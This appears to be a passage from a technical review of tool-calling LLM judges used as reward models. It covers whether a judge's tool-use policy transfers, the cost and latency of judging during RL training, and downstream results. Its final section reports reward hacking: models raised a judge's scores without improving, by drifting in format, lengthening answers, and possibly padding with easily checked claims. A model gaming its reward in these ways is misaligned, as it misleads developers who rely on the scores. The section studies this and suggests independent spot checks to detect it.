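Researchers have tested transfer more directly in agents. *AdaReasoner* (2026) trained a model to solve jigsaw puzzles with tools, then tested it on other visual tasks after giving all the tools new definitions but keeping their functions the same. The largest improvement came from randomising the tools in both the demonstrations and the reinforcement learning. Other versions of the training failed to improve the model's results on the new tasks, and some made them worse. A model can therefore come to depend on the particular tools it trains with, even when the replacements do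 the same job.

*Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) presents ToolMaster, an agent that learns to try out tools before relying on them. The researchers sorted test tools into three groups by how closely their documentation resembled that of familiar tools. The baseline agent favored the most similar tools even when it didn't need them, and ToolMaster's advantage was greatest on questions that needed an unfamiliar tool.

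A developer could make a test for judges harder in three steps. They would first rename a familiar tool and change the format of its arguments. Next, they would replace it with a related tool, such as a search engine that covers different documents. Finally, they would add a tool with a new function and a decoy that doesn't help with the task.

TIR-Judge would suit the last step. A developer could give it a search engine, describe the tool in its instructions and run it on the factuality items where it scored 64.8%. Untrained Qwen3-8B would need the same search engine and instructions, to separate the benefit of practice with Python from the benefit of search itself. Training might even lower the score if TIR-Judge kept writing code when it should search.

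### Why a higher score does not show that the policy transferred

Suppose an untrained judge scores 70% on a new benchmark and three trained judges each score 80%. The formula from the worked example allows very different explanations:

| Judge | Without tools | Gain from useful calls | Loss from harmful calls | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls selectively | 70 | 12 | 2 | 80 |
| Calls every time | 70 | 15 | 5 | 80 |
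| Never calls | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Only the first judge chooses its calls well. The second benefits from having a tool but doesn't decide when to use it, and the third has become better at judging by reading. Conversely, a judge may call at sensible times on a new benchmark without scoring higher, because its search engine doesn't cover the subject.

*Spurious Tool Use* shows how badly a policy can transfer with little effect on accuracy. The researchers trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which usually need a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually need Python. In one version, every factual question began with a label that looked like a reference to a web index. The label did not affect whether the question needed a search.

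On school math problems from GSM8K, adding the label raised the share of problems on which the agent searched from 0.9% to 40.1%, but accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. The agent could ignore the useless search results and still solve the problem, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the extra searches.

The labels mainly led the agent to overuse search, the tool it had learned to use best. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its mathematics hardly improved. Code-like labels on mathematics problems did not lead to a similar overuse of Python. The label's meaning also mattered, since code-like labels on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. Penalizing calls that another model rated unnecessary removed almost all of the effect.

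This test is easy to adapt for judges. The developer adds an irrelevant label or phrase to half the copies of each pair and compares how often the judge calls tools with and without it. Unlike the forced run, this test doesn't require knowing which calls would help.

A fair test also has to separate the effect of tools from the effect of extra training. *OpenVisTool* (2026), which trains models to inspect images with tools, controls for this by training four versions of a 9-billion-parameter model with the same training budget. All the versions that learned from tool trajectories beat the one that learned without them. On two benchmarks from new domains, however, the paper compares trained models with untrained ones that had no tools, so the gains there could come from either the tools or the extra training.

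A developer can test whether a calling policy has transferred by comparing the share of pairs on which the judge calls a tool with the share of useful calls it makes. In the worked example, the judge called on 40% of pairs and made 80% of the useful calls, twice as many as chance would give. If it called on 90% of pairs in a new benchmark and made 90% of the useful calls, its accuracy might rise, but its choice of when to call would be no better than chance. The developer should also test an untrained version, because the judge may have had some ability to select before training.

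*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that use tools, classifies OpenReward as a judge that searches when the evidence it has is too weak. If that is right, it should search less on RewardBench than on OpenReward's own test sets, because many RewardBench pairs can be judged without outside facts. Hu and colleagues report its accuracy on both, but not how often it searched.

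## Using the judge to train another model: time, cost and results

Training a downstream model can take thousands of judgments before each weight update, so delays and prices that hardly matter in a small evaluation add up quickly. Most studies of tool-calling judges avoid this problem by having the judge label answers before training starts, or by using it only to pick the best of several finished answers. Downstream models have usually improved, but often by small amounts.

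### Where the judge fits in training

One step of training with GRPO works like this:

1. The training software takes a batch of prompts.
2. The downstream model writes several answers to each prompt.
3. The judge scores the answers, calling tools where it needs them.
4. The software converts the scores to advantages and updates the downstream model. The judge's own weights stay fixed.

In the simplest arrangement, the software waits for every score before it updates the model. If it has enough capacity to run all the judgments at once, the time for one step is

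$$T_{\text{step}} = T_{\text{write}} + \max_i T_{\text{judge},i} + T_{\text{update}}$$

where $T_{\text{judge},i}$ is the time for judgment number $i$. The maximum means that the slowest judgment sets the pace for the whole batch.

A conventional reward model reads each answer once, so its scores arrive at about the same time. A tool-calling judge takes a less predictable amount of time because it may make one judgment without calling a tool, then have to repair code or wait for a slow website on the next. If one judgment in 1,000 hangs for a minute, a batch of 1,024 has a 64% chance of including at least one that hangs, and a batch of 3,584 has a 97% chance. The chips that train the downstream model may sit idle until the delayed judgments finish.

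### Counting the calls

For a batch of 128 prompts with eight answers each, a pointwise judge makes 1,024 judgments. A pairwise judge that compares every pair of answers makes 28 per prompt, or 3,584 in all. The table assumes a limit of three tool calls per judgment, as in TIR-Judge.

| Format | Judgments per batch | Tool calls per batch, at most | Tool calls in 100 batches, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
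| Pointwise | 1,024 | 3,072 | 307,200 |
| Every pair | 3,584 | 10,752 | 1,075,200 |
| Every pair, in both orders | 7,168 | 21,504 | 2,150,400 |

A pairwise judge could instead compare each answer with one fixed answer, which takes only 1,024 judgments. But each answer would either win or lose, so a group in which all eight answers win or all eight lose gives the downstream model no training signal.

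### Measured times and prices

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, trained small models to carry out tasks on live websites, with GPT-4.1 judging whether each attempt succeeded. A typical run needed 43,200 judge calls, which cost about $545, or 1.3 cents each. At that price, the example batch would cost about $13 with pointwise judging, or $45 if the judge compared every pair. For 100 batches, the cost would be roughly $1,300 or $4,500.

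This judge reads screenshots and a record of the agent's actions but calls no tools. Running the same model with search would cost more, because you would pay for the searches and for processing their results.

Search fees may be a small part of the total cost. *VeriFastScore* (2025) estimates the cost of VeriScore, a method that splits a long answer into single claims and looks each one up. VeriScore's 23 searches cost $0.01725, or 75 cents per 1,000. At that rate, the 3,072 tool calls in the pointwise batch would cost about $2.30 if they were all searches.

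Reading the evidence takes far more tokens than scoring answers without tools. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured about 33 searches and 336,000 input tokens for VeriScore, apparently for a single answer. At that rate, checking 1,024 answers would take 344 million input tokens. Feng and colleagues used about 120 million tokens in a complete 80-step run in which GPT-5 scored the answers without tools.

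Checking every claim is also slow. With FActScore, a similar method, computing the rewards took 1,056 seconds per training step, or about 29 hours over 100 steps. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes the standard fact-checking methods as too slow for online training and uses a faster version of VeriScore instead.

Judges of computer-using agents cause similar delays. In *SeekJudge* (2026), most of the training time not taken up by the agent's own work was spent waiting for judgments. An agentic judge built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, cost about a hundred times as much as SeekJudge on the same 43 cases.

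Waiting for scores may also explain much of the difference in GPU hours that Feng and colleagues report. Training took over 288 GPU hours with GPT-5 as the judge and 72 with RLAR, which scored answers with small reward models and short programs. GPT-5 runs on OpenAI's machines, so the team's own GPUs probably sat idle for much of the extra time. The models trained with GPT-5 also wrote longer answers, which would account for some of the difference.

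Tool calls don't always make a judge slower. Xu and colleagues report that TIR-Judge took no more time per judgment than the reasoning judges they compared it with, although they show this only in a chart. This is plausible because a few lines of Python can replace a long written count like the one in the letter example. The result may not hold for a judge that searches the web. A conventional reward model would still be faster because it writes nothing before giving a score.

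### Making fewer calls

RewardAgent saves searches by checking only the key differences between two answers. If it writes one query per pair and VeriScore makes 33 searches per answer, eight answers need 28 searches with RewardAgent and 264 with VeriScore. The percentage saving shrinks as the group grows, because the number of pairs rises faster than the number of answers. With 32 answers, RewardAgent would make 496 searches and VeriScore 1,056.

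The method misses errors that both answers share, but this matters less in GRPO than elsewhere. If all eight answers contain the same error, even a perfect judge would lower all their scores equally, which would leave their advantages unchanged. A more serious problem arises when two answers differ on many points and the judge checks only some of them.

Limiting the number of tool calls shortens the slowest judgments but makes the judge more likely to miss errors in long answers. If an answer makes 20 claims, one of them false, and the judge checks three at random, it has a 15% chance of finding the false one. A limit does less harm when the tool is a code interpreter, because one program can test several requirements.

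A developer can also train the judge to be brief. Xu and colleagues attribute TIR-Judge's speed to using its shortest successful trajectories as demonstrations. *OpenFC* (2026), which trains a fact-checking model, gives a bonus of up to 0.15 for tool use, versus up to 1 for the verdict, and reduces the bonus in steps as searches and page visits become redundant. Both methods could discourage the long searches that obscure claims sometimes need.

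The saving from calling tools only when the judge is unsure depends on how often the judge is both confident and right. In one of Badshah and colleagues' tests, keeping Qwen3-8B's error rate below 20% required a search for nearly every answer. A higher limit would require fewer searches but let through more of the judge's confident mistakes.

Caching (storing tool outputs for reuse) is particularly useful for groups of answers to the same prompt. When a judge compares every pair among eight answers, each answer appears in seven pairs. If the judge runs the same test on an answer each time it appears, caching the result cuts the number of tests per prompt from 56 to eight. Search results are harder to reuse because the judge may word its queries differently. A cached error affects every judgment that uses it, so one web page with false information could lead the judge to favor the wrong answers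 throughout a group.

### Doing the same work in less time

Running VeriScore's steps in parallel cut its time per answer from 234.5 seconds to 10.9, according to *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. The parallel version made almost the same number of searches and read almost as many tokens, so it saves little money. If a developer can run 64 checks at once, 1,024 answers take 16 rounds, which is about 3 minutes with the parallel version and over an hour with the slower one.

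VeriScore can do this because it lists the claims before it looks them up. A judge like OpenReward reads each result before it decides what to search for next, so it has to make its calls one at a time. The developer can still run many judgments at the same time, but search services may limit how many requests they accept at once. Writing all the queries in advance would remove the delay within each judgment, but the judge could no longer correct a poor query after seeing the results.

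Judging can also start before the downstream model has finished the batch. SeekJudge overlaps its judging with the agents' work. For written answers, a pointwise judge can start on each answer as soon as it is complete, but a pairwise judge has to wait until two are complete.

*MindWatcher* (2025) describes an agent that answers questions about images and sends each tool call as soon as it has written it. To avoid paying for image searches during training, the agent's developers built a local collection of over 300,000 images, which covers only the eight categories they chose, including cars, plants and landmarks.

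Switching to a cheaper search service can also change the results. MindWatcher tested three search engines on sports questions, and average accuracy ranged from 8.5% to 34.8%. The same engine came first in both sports and both languages tested, but its lead over the runner-up ranged from 6 to 32 points. A judge might be less sensitive than an agent to the choice of search engine, since it has candidate answers to guide its search, but a developer should test the judge again after switching.

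### Judging in advance

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* does much of the work before training the downstream model. It prepares checklists and trains reward models in advance, so it can score new answers without searching. This cuts the time spent computing rewards from 1,056 to 127 seconds per step. The preparation takes 20 hours, so the method saves time overall after about 78 steps. But a checklist can't cover every false claim that the downstream model might add later.

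A developer can also train the downstream model offline, on a fixed set of answers the judge has already labeled, whereas in online training the judge scores new answers as the model writes them. Offline training doesn't always need fewer judgments. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues had RewardAgent score eight answers to each of 20,000 instructions, for a total of 160,000 answers, as many as in 156 of the example batches. But no training chips sit idle during the scoring, and the developer can reuse the labels. However, the judge never scores the new mistakes the downstream model makes as it changes.

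A third way to prepare is distillation, which trains a small judge to copy the verdicts of an expensive one. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 attempts labelled by GPT-4.1. At 1.3 cents each, those labels would cost about $160, less than a third of the bill for one run. The small judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 new attempts, and the agents trained with the two judges did almost equally well on average:

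| Judge during training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| Distilled 8B judge | 68.9 | 67.3 | 68.7 | 68.3 |

The averages are equal, but the results differ by about 5 points in opposite directions on two of the three tests, so the judges may not be fully interchangeable.

Distillation suits this task because the small judge can see the same screenshots as GPT-4.1. A small judge that copied OpenReward's verdicts without its search tools would lack the evidence behind them. Even having the evidence may not be enough. *VeriFastScore* describes an attempt to train a model to output a factuality score directly, without first splitting the answer into claims and checking them. The model received the search evidence, but the attempt was abandoned because its scores correlated poorly with the correct ones.

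### Selecting the best of several answers

Best-of-n selection uses the judge without training another model. A language model writes $n$ answers to a question and the judge picks one. This shows whether the judge can recognise a good answer among many by the same model, which is close to what it would do in training. But the model and judge must repeat this work for every question. To select from 32 answers, a judge could score each one separately, compare all 496 pairs, or run a knockout tournament. The tournament needs only 31 comparisons, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer.

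Xu and colleagues tested TIR-Judge on two years of the AIME mathematics competition, the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, and IFEval. TIR-Judge's selections were better, on average across several language models, than those of RRM, a judge that reasons without tools, and than taking the most common answer. Its lead over RRM was 3.9 to 6.7 points on the AIME and BigCodeBench tests. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a lead of that size on one year's test is one or two problems per model. RRM's different training data could also explain part of the lead.

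Peng and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o each write 32 answers per question to questions from TriviaQA and two tests of instruction following, IFEval and CELLO. RewardAgent chose better answers than ArmoRM, the conventional reward model it builds on. Results improved further when the researchers skipped the router and always ran the right module, so the router's mistakes lead to worse choices of answer. As with TIR-Judge, the scores appear only in charts.

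### Offline training on the judge's labels

RewardAgent and OpenReward have supplied labels for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without running a reward model during training. Peng and colleagues chose DPO because reinforcement learning would have taken too many resources.

They trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on two sets of answers. One came from UltraFeedback, which has four answers to each prompt from various models, and the other came from Zephyr itself. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and treated the first as better.

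| Labels from | Answers from | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval | CELLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| ArmoRM | UltraFeedback | 52.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| RewardAgent | UltraFeedback | 55.1 | 44.1 | 59.4 | 60.1 |
| ArmoRM | Zephyr | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 |
| RewardAgent | Zephyr | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 |

The benefit of training on RewardAgent's labels instead of ArmoRM's depended heavily on which answers the judge labelled. With Zephyr's own answers, the trained model scored 58.2 on IFEval using RewardAgent's labels and 52.7 using ArmoRM's. With UltraFeedback's answers, the difference was only 0.8 points, and ArmoRM's labels gave slightly better results on TruthfulQA and CELLO.

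The gains on IFEval and CELLO are the best evidence that tools helped, because RewardAgent runs Python to check explicit requirements. On TriviaQA, RewardAgent's labels barely raised the score above the original model's 54.8, while ArmoRM's lowered it by 2 to 3 points. Search also probably played no part in the TriviaQA result, because this version of RewardAgent takes its facts from a language model's memory by default.

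Hu and colleagues used OpenReward to label UltraFeedback pairs and compared its labels with those of RM-R1, which has no tools. OpenReward chose the better answer 75.2% of the time and RM-R1 68.9%. The table shows how this difference affected Qwen2.5-7B after DPO.

| Labels from | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 39.04 | 48.55 | 50.19 | 45.93 |
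| RM-R1 | 41.00 | 48.81 | 51.53 | 47.11 |
| OpenReward | 43.33 | 50.63 | 50.12 | 48.03 |

OpenReward led by 6 points in labelling accuracy, but the model trained with its labels led by 0.9 points. On TriviaQA, which tests plain factual recall, that model did worse than the one trained with RM-R1's labels and no better than the original. Training on preferences may teach a model to avoid false claims without giving it many new facts, so the TriviaQA result isn't necessarily a failure of the judge. This explanation would also fit the larger gain on TruthfulQA. With a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, OpenReward led on all three tests, averaging 39.03 compared with 37.99 for RM-R1.

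### Online training with the judge in the loop

Themis is the oldest of these judges and the one its developers tested online. Li and colleagues first trained Vicuna-7B on example answers. They then trained it further with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO, using scores from either Themis or a conventional reward model.

Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to a reference text, was 11.19 for the original model and 8.14 after training on the examples. PPO then lowered it to 8.10 with the conventional reward model and 7.88 with Themis. Almost all of the improvement came before either reward model was used. Perplexity is a poor test of what Themis was meant to add, because a fluent sentence with the wrong number can have a low perplexity.

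A human evaluation on 200 prompts is more relevant. Li and colleagues report that the model trained with Themis had an average win rate of 32% against the one trained with the conventional reward model, with the largest gains on factual questions and arithmetic. They sometimes write the figure as "+32%", which could mean the share of wins minus the share of losses. If 32% is the share of wins, the model won about 64 comparisons, and since it won more often than it lost, over a third were ties. The model trained with Themis comes out ahead on either reading, but by quite different margins.

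RLAR also supplied rewards for online training with GRPO, and gave slightly better average results than GPT-5 as a judge. But its router assigns each answer to a reward model or a short program, so the result is only weak evidence about judges that decide on tool calls during each judgment.

Judges trained by reinforcement learning have been tested less in online use. Hu and colleagues trained downstream models offline, and Xu and colleagues left training downstream models with TIR-Judge to future work.

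| Judge | Use of its verdicts | Online or offline | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | PPO | Online | Perplexity of 7.88 | 8.10 with a conventional reward model |
| RLAR | GRPO | Online | Average of 47.2 | 45.9 with GPT-5 as the judge |
| RewardAgent | DPO | Offline | IFEval score of 58.2 | 52.7 with ArmoRM |
| OpenReward | DPO | Offline | Average of 48.03 | 47.11 with RM-R1 |
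| TIR-Judge | Best-of-n selection | No training | 3.9 to 6.7 points higher on harder tests | RRM |

### Downstream models that exploit the judge

Online training gives the downstream model many chances to find answers that the judge overrates. Yang and colleagues saw this when they replaced GPT-4.1 with an untrained 8-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-VL-8B. The downstream model's training rewards rose higher than with the other judges, but its success rate on real tasks was much lower. The distilled judge of the same size didn't cause this problem, so size alone doesn't explain the failure.

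Feng and colleagues found two subtler examples. Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K fell from 32% to 0% after training with any of three conventional reward models. The instructions asked for the final number after a particular marker, but the model had learned to put it in a box, as another dataset in the training mixture required. The zero therefore reflects the wrong format, not an inability to do arithmetic. The reward models had not penalised this error, which a short program could have caught. The model trained with RLAR scored 93.7%.

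The other example is length. The downstream models' answers on a chat test became 33% to 37% longer after training with GPT-5 as the judge, and about 7% shorter after training with RLAR. GPT-5 also graded the chat test, and the models trained with it as the judge scored highest, so part of their lead may come from GPT-5 favoring longer answers.

A judge that checks facts can push a model in the opposite direction, toward saying very little. If the reward is the share of claims that the evidence supports, an answer with two claims, both supported, scores 1, while one with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.9. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward that counters this with extra credit for detail and relevance.

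A model may also learn to exploit the way a judge uses tools. If the judge makes at most three searches, the model might pad its answers with true, easily checked claims that use up the limit. If the judge ignores claims for which it finds no evidence, the model might favor details too obscure to look up. And if the judge's program misreads a certain format, the model may learn to write in that format. These are predictions, since the papers on Themis, RewardAgent, OpenReward and TIR-Judge don't report tests of whether a downstream model learned to exploit the judge. Offline training and best-of-n selection also give a model much less opportunity to exploit it.

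A developer can watch for exploitation of the judge by regularly checking a few answers with a slower, independent method. Checking every claim in 50 answers after every ten batches would take about 1,650 searches each time, compared with up to 30,720 tool calls for the pointwise judgments in those batches. If the judge's scores keep rising while the independent scores fall, the downstream model is probably learning to raise the judge's scores without improving its answers.
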